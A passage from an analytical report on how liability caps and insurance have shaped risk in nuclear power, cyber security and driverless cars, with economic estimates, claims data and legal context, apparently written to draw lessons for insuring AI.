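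The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, a title that also describes the pool. A company with twenty reactors would now owe up to $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Running its own reactors well would not protect it from that bill, so it can reduce the risk only by making other operators more careful.

The dates don't fit this explanation well, though. Congress created the pool in 1975, but operators did not begin peer inspections until after the accident four years later. Each reactor then owed only about $5 million to the pool, which was probably too little to make a utility inspect its rivals. Operators had more to fear from the public and the government, which could hold every plant responsible for a failure at one. The pool did not start the inspections, though it has since grown into a serious financial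 threat to operators.

Peer pressure also had limits. In Rees's account, the institute for years pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, without much success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's pressure had more effect after the shutdown. The institute sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management, and the top executives left.

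### What is the cap worth?

The cap is a subsidy to the extent that somebody else bears the losses above it. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely an accident is to cost more than the cap, and by how much. Economists' estimates of the subsidy have differed by a factor of more than thirty.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell published the first well-known estimate of the cap's subsidy to nuclear power in 1990, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They inferred the cost of covering much larger losses from the premiums insurers charged for existing cover, and calculated a subsidy of about $22 million per reactor per year under the cap as Congress revised it in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes replied in 1998 that the calculation contained a mistake and corrected the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office,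 in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

Part of the difference comes from the arithmetic that Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected. Part comes from the cap, which rose from about $7 billion after the 1988 revision to over $10 billion by 2008, so less of the damage from any accident would exceed it. The rest comes from guesses about accidents that have not happened. Premiums for small losses are a poor guide to large ones. Insurers collected about $2.5 billion in nuclear liability premiums between 1957 and 2017 and paid out $522 million through 2018, most of it in legal costs. The gap between premiums and payouts could reflect caution, the refunds, or the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and sixty years of claims are not enough to tell which.

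A rough calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5 percent chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years. If that figure covers the whole fleet of 94 reactors, the chance is roughly 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Their worst modelled accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant, depending on the site, and they estimate that Fukushima caused over $200 billion in damage. The table gives the expected loss above today's $16.3 billion cap, first if one core accident in ten is that bad and then if all of them are.

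| Cost of the accident | One core accident in ten is this bad | Every core accident is this bad |
|---|---|---|
| $57 billion | $0.2 million per reactor per year | $2 million |
| $200 billion | $0.9 million | $9 million |

The second column is far too pessimistic, since the core damage at Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant. But the table covers most of the published range even with no disagreement about economics.

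All these figures may understate the cap's value to a utility. The industry still regards the cap as a condition of building any new reactor, which seems odd if the subsidy is only $600,000 a year. The reason is probably the same one that leads a small firm to pay $300 to insure against an expected loss of $200. An investor in a reactor worries about losing the whole company, and no insurer would sell enough cover to remove that worry. A private insurer that tried would have to hold tens of billions of dollars against a single accident, and the amount it added to the premium for that capital would far exceed the expected loss.

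However, bankruptcy limits what a company can pay whether or not Congress sets a cap. The Act makes far more money available to victims than a judgment-proof utility like the one in Shavell's example could pay, but it is a subsidy compared with a law that somehow made operators pay in full. The Congressional Research Service reports both arguments, and both are right because they compare the Act with different alternatives.

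### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three reactors overheated and melted. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. The $200 billion estimate is higher because it also counts things like replacement electricity and lost reputation.

A similar accident at an American plant would cost more than the industry's cover by either estimate. The limit for one reactor is $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it would rise to $47.8 billion if three reactors failed at one site, because owners would have to contribute once for each reactor. The higher limit is still only about half of the lower estimate and a quarter of the higher one. Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

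Japanese law made the operator, TEPCO, liable without limit but required only about $1.1 billion of insurance or other funds. TEPCO could not pay for the Fukushima accident, so the government set up a body to support it, with contributions from other nuclear utilities and 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) in government bonds. Unlimited liability therefore did not protect the state from the cost. Removing the American cap probably would not either, unless the law also required operators to show that they could pay.

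American insurers hardly reacted to Fukushima. One company left the pool, but premiums did not change because of the accident. In 2017 the insurers raised the cover they offered per site from $375 million to $450 million, and in January 2024 they raised it to $500 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. The NRC required plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Operators placed extra backup equipment at their sites and opened two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more. Nineteen American reactors shared the basic design of the ones that failed. The regulator and the industry changed the safeguards at these reactors, and there is no sign that premiums pushed them to do so.

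### Restraint, licensing and the regulator

Trout and colleagues, who suggest a mutual insurer for AI developers, count nuclear power among the technologies that insurance made possible. The history supports this only if the legal cap on liability counts as insurance. Private insurers offered four times as much coverage as they had ever offered any industry, and utilities still refused to build. They went ahead when Congress capped their liability. The cap did more to permit risk-taking than insurance that charges a premium in place of supervision, because nobody paid a premium for the losses above the cap.

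The cap was not enough to keep the industry growing, however. The number of American reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020 as cheap natural gas and subsidised renewables undercut them. Each closure also takes up to $166 million out of the pool, which leaves less cover for victims even though the damage any one reactor could do stays the same.

There is a reasonable case that operators became more careful. The United States has had no significant reactor accident since 1979. The NRC tracks events that could have led to core damage, and over the decade to 2020 these declined in six of its eight categories and stayed flat in the other two. But every large reactor belonged to the pool, underwent peer inspection and needed the NRC's permission to run, so there is no comparison group like Illinois's fuel tanks. I think the peer inspections deserve some of the credit and the liability premium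 very little, since most of the premium depends on things operators cannot change. The NRC could also refuse a permit or shut a plant, which no insurer could do.

Insurers also depend on the regulator for information, because they consider a plant's regulatory performance and abnormal events when they adjust its premium for its operating record. They may get less of that information. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC's rules in 2025 and made it official policy to quadruple the country's reactor fleet by 2050. *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the commission has proposed less reporting of non-emergency events, more flexible control-room staffing and changes to its earthquake requirements. If the NRC adopts those rules, insurers and peer inspectors will have to do more of the checking themselves, under a liability cap that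 Congress has extended to 2065.

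## Cyber insurance: pricing a risk that keeps changing

Cyber insurance, which covers hacked computers, stolen data and the lawsuits that follow, is the closest digital precedent for insuring AI. Unlike nuclear insurers, who had almost no accidents to learn from, cyber insurers have had tens of thousands of claims. But the criminals behind most of these claims change their methods when the old ones stop working. In 2026, insurers began changing cyber policies to deal with AI agents.

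### Why the first policies covered data breaches

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. People who learned of a theft began to sue, and *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance industry to those lawsuits. The paper cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, about six times what it spent on notifying victims.

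The notification laws also gave insurers data on breaches. Companies did not have to report ransomware, spying or attacks that knocked their systems offline, and most kept quiet about them to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore began with data breaches, the only kind of incident for which they had some figures, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

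In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to improve computer security as they had improved fire safety by encouraging sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to customers who installed them, and revise their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could.

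### The ransomware surge

Ransomware locks a company's files until somebody pays. Insurers had extended cyber policies to cover it by 2020, when it accounted for three quarters of American cyber claims, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by Carrier Management.

Insurers judge their pricing by the *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims. A study by the broker Aon, summarised by Carrier Management, found that the American cyber loss ratio rose from 44.9 percent in 2019 to 67 percent in 2020, although customers made about 5.6 claims per 1,000 policies in both years. Claims had become much more expensive. The average payment on a closed claim under a standalone cyber policy rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $359,000 in 2020 (Carrier Management, 2021). Aon's figures imply that total losses rose from about $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion over the same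 period. An insurer that relied on past claims would have predicted the number of claims accurately but badly underestimated their total cost.

The broker Marsh reported that cyber insurance prices in the United States rose 130 percent in the last quarter of 2021, after a 96 percent rise the quarter before. Some British customers paid more than four times as much as before, according to S&P Global (2022). Insurers also reduced coverage. Leader's Edge's *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* describes policies that paid only half their usual limit for ransomware, and new exclusions for "known vulnerabilities".

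Most customers paid the higher prices. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), from the association of state insurance regulators, shows that premiums at American insurers rose from $2.75 billion in 2020 to $7.26 billion in 2022, while the number of policies fell by less than 3 percent. Many of those policies are cheap additions to a general business policy, so the count may hide large companies that cut back. Still, if higher prices for cover made companies do less with computers, the effect should have appeared in these years, and the premium figures show no sign of it.

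### What insurers could not find out

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers failed to make their customers more secure because they lacked the information to do so. An insurer can reward care only if it knows roughly how often attacks happen, how well each customer has protected itself and which protections work.

Cyber risk was hard to price because few incidents became public and because attackers, unlike the hazards boiler insurers dealt with, adapted to each new defence. In 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff think the country could have started collecting such reports twenty years earlier if officials had not left the job to insurers.

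Most insurers use a long questionnaire to find out how secure a customer is. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers could test customers' systems instead, but they hold back because brokers and customers dislike intrusive checks and a rival will offer an easier process. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security then saves little or nothing on its premium, as in the earlier example, where an $80 precaution earned no discount.

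The third gap is the most surprising, because insurers should be able to learn from claims which safeguards work. Anaesthesia researchers had detailed files on individual claims, but in cyber insurance the equivalent file often doesn't exist because of how lawyers run investigations. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with attacks. After a breach, a lawyer usually hires the technical investigators and directs their work, because this gives the company a better chance of keeping the findings out of court.

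Two court rulings in 2020 made that protection look unreliable, and many lawyers decided it was safer to have no written findings. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer described hearing nine ideas for improving a client's security and replying, "that's great but don't put those in the report", in case the client adopted only three and suffered another attack.

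Insurers almost never receive the investigators' findings in writing. They get a phone call, often with a lawyer relaying the findings, and one broker said that lawyers would not let insurers photograph their slides. Insurers accept this partly because a damaging report could help a customer lose a lawsuit, and the insurer would have to pay. Lawyers who got much of their work through insurers were especially likely to insist that no report be written.

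Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these habits are across thousands of incidents. But the accounts come from both sides of the arrangement, and several insurers complained about it. The accounts support the last step in Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, that insurers became good at limiting what a customer owes after an attack without making the next attack less likely. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that this sometimes happens and thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability will stop it.

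### The case for cyber insurers

Trout replies that cyber insurers did learn, though slowly. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed to require safeguards including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of intrusion. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible, but neither writer compares insured companies with uninsured ones, and companies had other reasons to adopt it.

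There is also a little more evidence now about which precautions help. Marsh compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious one, according to Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. These companies are probably careful in other ways too, so the rehearsals may explain only part of the difference.

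Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based on revenue does not reward care, but it grows with the business, so it puts some price on the level of activity. Shavell found the same effect in strict liability. Trout is right in principle, but the best available test, the 2021 repricing, had no obvious effect on activity.

Cyber insurance recovered as a business. Its loss ratio had fallen below 50 percent by 2024, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*. It rose to 53 percent in 2025 as insurers competed on price, passing 50 percent for the first time since the ransomware surge. By early 2026, prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, and claims by outsiders against insured companies, which take years to settle, were up 30 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

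Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers and gave fraudsters frightened people to deceive. On this view, insurers had priced cyberattacks well but failed to foresee a pandemic. Aon's figures do not fit this explanation well, because more easy targets should have produced more claims, and the frequency of claims did not change in 2020. The reason the forecast failed also matters little to a customer or a regulator. AI insurers, too, may face losses from causes their models omit.

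An insurer can achieve a good loss ratio by raising premiums enough to cover claims, so a good ratio does not show that customers became safer. NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40 percent more than the year before, on the same number of policies. That is about 11 claims per 1,000 policies, roughly twice the rate Aon found in 2020. But the average ransom that Aon's American clients paid fell by 77 percent in 2024, which the regulators attributed to better security and negotiating.

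### Do insured companies suffer fewer attacks?

The most direct evidence comes from Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen. Some executives worried that buying insurance would attract criminals, who might expect an insured victim to pay. *MythBusters* used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion, some of which bought cyber insurance during that time while others never did. The researchers matched companies whose risk of attack had followed a similar trend beforehand, adjusted for size, industry and location, and compared what happened after one group bought cover.

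Marsh's study found no evidence that buying insurance led to more ransomware attacks. It does not report that insurance led to fewer attacks either, though Marsh sells insurance and had reason to report such a benefit. If insurers' demands were making customers much harder to attack, the study should have found fewer attacks among insured clients. However, it assumes that each client used only one broker, so some companies in the uninsured group may have bought cover elsewhere. Uninsured companies also have less reason to tell a broker about an attack, which would make them look safer than they are and could hide a real benefit of insurance. The result covers the number of attacks, not how much damage they did.

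Insurance may help by limiting the damage from a breach. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical study, finds that insurance usually leads a company to spend less on preventing a breach, the familiar moral hazard, and more on containing one, because the insurer shares the cost of the response. An insured victim has lawyers, investigators and negotiators ready to call. This suits a company that expects to be attacked anyway, and it is consistent with the smaller ransoms, but it is much closer to making a risk affordable than to reducing it.

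### NotPetya and the war exclusion

So far, the losses have come from separate criminal attacks on individual companies. Accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes many claims at once, is harder for cyber insurers to manage because their customers rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. A fuel insurer can spread its policies across several states, but a cyber insurer gains little by selling to companies in different countries if they all run Windows.

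In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack caused about $10 billion of damage, according to Trout. S&P Global (2025) reports that it cost insurers more than $3 billion, still the most for any cyberattack.

The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, but its insurers refused to pay, citing a standard war exclusion written with armies in mind. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London had told the insurers in its market to exclude war and the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Schwarcz and Wolff say that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure.

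NotPetya was largely a case of silent cover, and the insurers who paid for it had mostly not charged for it. Trout treats it as a success for the insurers' pricing, because the American cyber loss ratio in 2017 was only 32.4 percent. But American insurers collected $1.35 billion in cyber premiums in 2016 and $2.26 billion in 2019, so that ratio means they paid out well under $1 billion on cyber policies in 2017. Most of the $3 billion in insured losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy, in other countries or in later years. Merck, for example, claimed on its property insurance.

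### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout puts the worldwide cost at tens of billions of dollars, and estimates of insured losses range from $400 million to $1.5 billion.

| Event | Total loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Over $3 billion | About 30 percent |
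| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Tens of billions | $0.4–1.5 billion | Under 10 percent |

By contrast, the broker Willis found that insurance adequately covered more than 95 percent of the average data breach loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Willis looked only at insured customers who had made a claim, so its figure excludes companies without cover. But even insured companies have little protection against a failure that hits many companies at once, because insurers keep deductibles high and limit how much cover they sell.

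Marsh's *UK cyber claims trends 2025* records a burst of claims in Britain from the CrowdStrike outage, but early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Trout counts this as another sign of good pricing and adds that cyber insurers' profits also depend on exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. In this case the limits on cover seem to matter more than the pricing, since insurers lost little because their customers bore most of the loss.

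A large enough cyber disaster could overwhelm insurers. One 2023 estimate put insured US losses from a once-in-250-years cyber disaster at $30 billion, about three times the cyber premiums insurers there collect in a year. Worldwide, insurers pass more than half of cyber premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers, and five reinsurers hold about 62 percent of that business. Insurers have asked the US government for a backstop like the one nuclear power received, but officials and insurers have not settled which attacks would count as catastrophic or what the government would want in return.

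### Did the gap in cover slow anyone down?

There is little sign that it did. In their report, the regulators expect shared failures to matter more because companies "continue to integrate more third-party solutions". Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describe growing interdependence among critical infrastructure, and Willis finds that suppliers are responsible for a growing share of losses. This evidence is weak because nobody has compared companies that had cover for a supplier's failure with those that did not. Still, like the railways' uninsured locomotives, it counts against the CSIS view that businesses need cover to go ahead.

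The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked on 31 August 2025, and it built no cars in September. S&P Global found that the large attacks of 2025 did not push up cyber insurance prices, partly because some victims had too little insurance or none.

The utilities that held out for a liability cap were deciding on one enormous investment, and they knew which disaster they feared. Companies, by contrast, came to depend on shared software one subscription at a time. Each subscription saved money immediately, competitors were buying the same products, and few managers are likely to have asked who would pay if a supplier's update failed everywhere at once.

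## Driverless cars: when claims data favour the machine

Car crashes are much easier to insure than cyberattacks. They happen every day, police and insurers record them, and road hazards, unlike hackers, do not adapt to new safeguards. When cars began to drive themselves, insurers already knew how often human drivers crashed and how much those crashes cost. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far fewer claims per mile than human drivers, so driving is the clearest case in which insurance data favour autonomy.

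Engineers grade automated driving by level. A Waymo robotaxi is Level 4, meaning it does all the driving within certain areas and conditions, with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is Level 2. It steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road throughout the trip and be ready to take over.

### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

In December 2024 Waymo (2024) announced the results of a study with Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers. The study used liability claims against Waymo as a proxy for crashes its cars caused, since a driver who runs into a parked robotaxi normally has no claim against it. It counted these claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles.

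*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the claim counts behind the percentages. The third column below shows roughly how many claims human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from the reductions.

| Claims for | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against drivers of the newest cars |
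|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88 percent | 86 percent |
| Injury | 2 | About 25 | 92 percent | 90 percent |

The last column compares Waymo with recent cars that have features such as automatic braking, because part of Waymo's advantage could come from its vehicles being newer and better than many cars on the road. The two columns differ little, which suggests that better vehicles don't explain most of the advantage.

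Two injury claims are too few to give a precise percentage. If claims arrive at random, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 over that distance, so the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent. Even 71 percent would be a large improvement. Injury claims can also take years to settle, so the cost of the two claims was less certain than their number.

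The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause about a third of one death over the study's distance. Waymo also chose where to operate, and its driverless cars stayed off motorways in those years. Waymo staff co-wrote the study.

### A check by the insurers' institute

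The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has since checked Waymo's record with different data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Until 2025 these included trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside in a parking lot, whereas people often don't report even serious crashes. A simple count would therefore have made the robotaxis look worse than human drivers.

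The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents and removed those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to the car's expensive sensors, which a light bump can break. They judged that a reasonable person would have done so in 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

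Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Injury crashes were 81 percent less common, close to the 82 percent that Waymo now reports from its own analysis.

The 68 percent figure is lower than the reductions in the Swiss Re study mainly because it counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo's car was clearly the main cause of only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly of another five. Waymo's cars were 91 percent less likely than human drivers to hit the vehicle in front but only 40 percent less likely to be hit from behind. Liability claims better predict what an insurer will pay, but pedestrians and passengers have more reason to care about every crash.

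Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent below in San Francisco. Its own rates in the two cities differed less, at 1.10 and 1.56 crashes per million miles. The human rate was nearly twice as high in Phoenix, perhaps partly because Arizona requires drivers to report crashes with $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why so few people were hurt. The human baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

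The Swiss Re study relies on Waymo for its mileage figures and on the researchers' judgement of written descriptions. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, reaches a similar conclusion using different records, which makes the Swiss Re result much more credible. It describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### One company's record

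Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes in San Francisco among Waymo, human Uber drivers and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also ran robotaxis there. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber drivers had 15.5, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after it began commercial service. These figures include minor bumps, which Uber drivers might not have reported, but this cannot explain the difference between Cruise and Waymo, which had to follow the same reporting rules.

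In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month because California suspended its permit to run driverless cars, not because an insurer raised premiums or refused cover.

Jang asks how an insurer should use Waymo's record to set a price in a new city. Insurers usually combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers, using a weight called *credibility*. In the classic formula, that weight is

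Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the amount of driving observed, and K is larger when claims are more random or when the groups being compared are more alike. The estimated risk is Z times the city's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the average rate. If a city has had 1 crash per million miles, the average is 2 and Z is 0.46, the estimate is 1.54.

Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang found that each city's own record should get a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the city with the most informative record got more than half of its estimate from elsewhere. Over 90 percent of the miles came from three of the cities, and a new city may have different roads, weather and pedestrians. Each software release can also change the risk suddenly, which rarely happens with human drivers. Jang estimates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether a more sophisticated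 way of matching similar cities improves the predictions.

Some insurers want more evidence before they offer discounts. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, wants data on how often and why automated cars cause claims, and how much the repairs cost, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). APCIA, another insurers' association, is more enthusiastic. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, it says insurers have an essential role in "encouraging the safe and efficient introduction" of the technology and asks for freedom to develop new prices for it.

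### Half-price miles

In January 2026 Lemonade, an American insurer, launched what it calls Autonomous Car insurance for Tesla owners in Arizona. It charges about half its normal per-mile rate when Full Self-Driving is on, and says its prices will fall further as the technology becomes safer. A customer who used the system for half their miles would save about a quarter of the mileage part of the bill. In October Lemonade extended the policy to older Teslas (Lemonade, 2026), at a smaller discount of 30 percent according to the market-news site Kavout. By November it offered the policy in six states.

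The evidence for the discount came from Tesla. Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another presentation to legislators, cites a roughly 50 percent reduction in crashes that Tesla reported. Tesla North's *Using Tesla FSD?* (2026) gives the figure as 52 percent, so Lemonade passed on nearly all of the reported reduction. Tesla also supplies the data that show when the system is on, and Lemonade could not price these miles without them. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* points out that carmakers control such data.

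Tesla benefits when its system looks safe, and a comparison of crash rates may mislead even if every crash is counted correctly, because drivers choose when to turn the system on. If they use it on clear, familiar roads and take over at confusing junctions, more of the difficult miles will be driven manually. Half as many crashes also may not cost half as much, since the cost depends on how severe they are and how expensive the car is to repair.

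Tesla's own insurer is much less generous than Lemonade. According to Electrek, it takes at most 10 percent off certain parts of the cover, and gives the full 10 percent only to customers who use the system for at least half their driving. Tesla may feel less need to compete for its own customers, or the saving on claims may be smaller than its crash figures suggest. EMARKETER sees Lemonade's discount partly as a way to attract well-off electric-car owners, who pay about 42 percent more for insurance than owners of petrol cars. That aim might lead Lemonade to offer a larger discount than its evidence justifies.

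Lemonade's third-quarter summary reports that its car insurance premiums grew 63 percent in a year, but gives no claims results for the Tesla policy. Until such results appear, the discount reflects a forecast of lower claims. Insurance Business' *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer* adds that claims under one version of the software may have limited relevance to the next.

The policy's name also suggests more than the data can support. Tesla acknowledges that the system does not make its cars autonomous, according to Briefly's *Insurer Lemonade pitches Tesla drivers cheaper rates for Full Self-Driving' Use*, and a camera in the car checks that drivers are paying attention. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together. If the software alone would cause ten crashes per million miles and an attentive driver prevents nine, the insurer sees only one.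 If the driver stops watching, the rate could rise tenfold with no change in the software.

So far Lemonade has used supervised miles to price supervised driving, which is reasonable. An insurer would make a serious mistake by applying the same rate to Teslas with nobody at the wheel. The Swiss Re study avoids this problem because it counted only driverless miles.

Even with a driver present, the discount could weaken supervision over time. Electrek lists the software version and sensor data among the factors that affect the price, but not the driver's attention. IIHS warns that watching an automated system is monotonous, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. An insurer that rewards people for turning the system on, but not for watching it, encourages them to do more of their driving in a mode where attention fades. Lemonade would pay for some of the resulting crashes, so it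 has a reason to monitor attention if it can get the data.

### Who pays when no one is driving

After an ordinary crash, the victim usually has to show that a driver was careless, and the driver's insurer then pays. If the car was driving itself, there may be no careless person to blame. The victim could sue the manufacturer, but proving a fault in the software would require experts and access to the company's records.

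Britain makes the car's insurer pay first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer owes compensation for an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove a fault in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can also refuse or limit payment to an owner who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

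The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the rules for which cars count as self-driving. The government must authorise each type, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while it drives itself, though they keep other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car can drive itself, so "Autonomous Car insurance" might be a difficult name to use for a supervised system in Britain. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

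Sending every victim to one insurer resembles the channelling of nuclear liability to a reactor's operator, though British law does not cap injury claims. This arrangement pays victims sooner, but how much it encourages safer software depends on how easily insurers can then recover the money from manufacturers. If recovery is easy, the cost reaches the manufacturers, who can fix the software. If the technical disputes are too expensive, insurers will absorb the losses and spread them across all motorists' premiums.

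*State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) reports that 38 US states have rules on liability cover for testing or operating automated vehicles. Many let a company insure itself, deposit money or buy a bond instead of buying insurance. A company as rich as Alphabet can pay for its own crashes, so it has a financial reason to prevent them even without an insurer. If a small operator's car crashes, the deposit or bond may be the only money that victims can collect.

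### Harm per mile and total harm

A lower rate of harm per mile reduces total harm only if mileage does not grow enough to offset it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes figures going back a century.

| Year | Road deaths in the United States | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 billion | 24.09 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 1.26 trillion | 4.33 |
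| 2023 | 40,901 | 3.25 trillion | 1.26 |

Between 1921 and 2023 the death rate per mile fell by 95 percent, but Americans drove 59 times as many miles, so deaths tripled. After 1972 the rate fell faster than driving grew, and deaths dropped by a quarter. Better cars, roads and medical care contributed, as did laws on seat belts and drunk driving.

Car insurance may have made the roads more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory. They based their analysis on the new laws, which pushed drivers into buying cover whether or not they were cautious. Simply comparing insured and uninsured drivers would be misleading, because cautious people are probably more likely to buy cover.

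They found that wider insurance led to more road deaths, which they attributed to moral hazard. They also found that no-fault laws, under which people claim for their injuries from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver, raised deaths by about 6 percent. However, a 2001 study by David Loughran of the research institute RAND found no such effect on fatal accidents. States may also have changed in other ways when they passed their insurance laws. Still, their findings fit Shavell's prediction that compulsory cover can reduce care when insurers cannot observe how carefully customers behave. In those years insurers knew a driver's age, address and past accidents, but little about how they drove from day to day.

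The company that writes a driverless car's software, rather than the passenger, decides how carefully the car drives, and it has records of what happened on every trip. This should make moral hazard easier to control if the insurer can see the records and the company bears enough of the cost of crashes.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the number of crashes rose from 16 to 47 because its cars drove many more miles. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and Jang reports 170.7 million a year later and 200 million in February 2026.

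Robotaxi crashes can increase without increasing total crashes. At the human crash rate, the miles robotaxis drove in 2024 would have produced more than three times as many crashes. But not every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Some trips happen only because a robotaxi is available, and the cars also travel empty between passengers. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its 68 percent advantage per mile would shrink to 36 percent per mile with a passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the public benefit, and call for more research comparing robotaxi mileage with that of ordinary ride-hailing.

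The next table shows how much travel could grow before total harm returned to its old level, if automated cars did all the driving.

| Measure | Reduction per mile | Growth in miles that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
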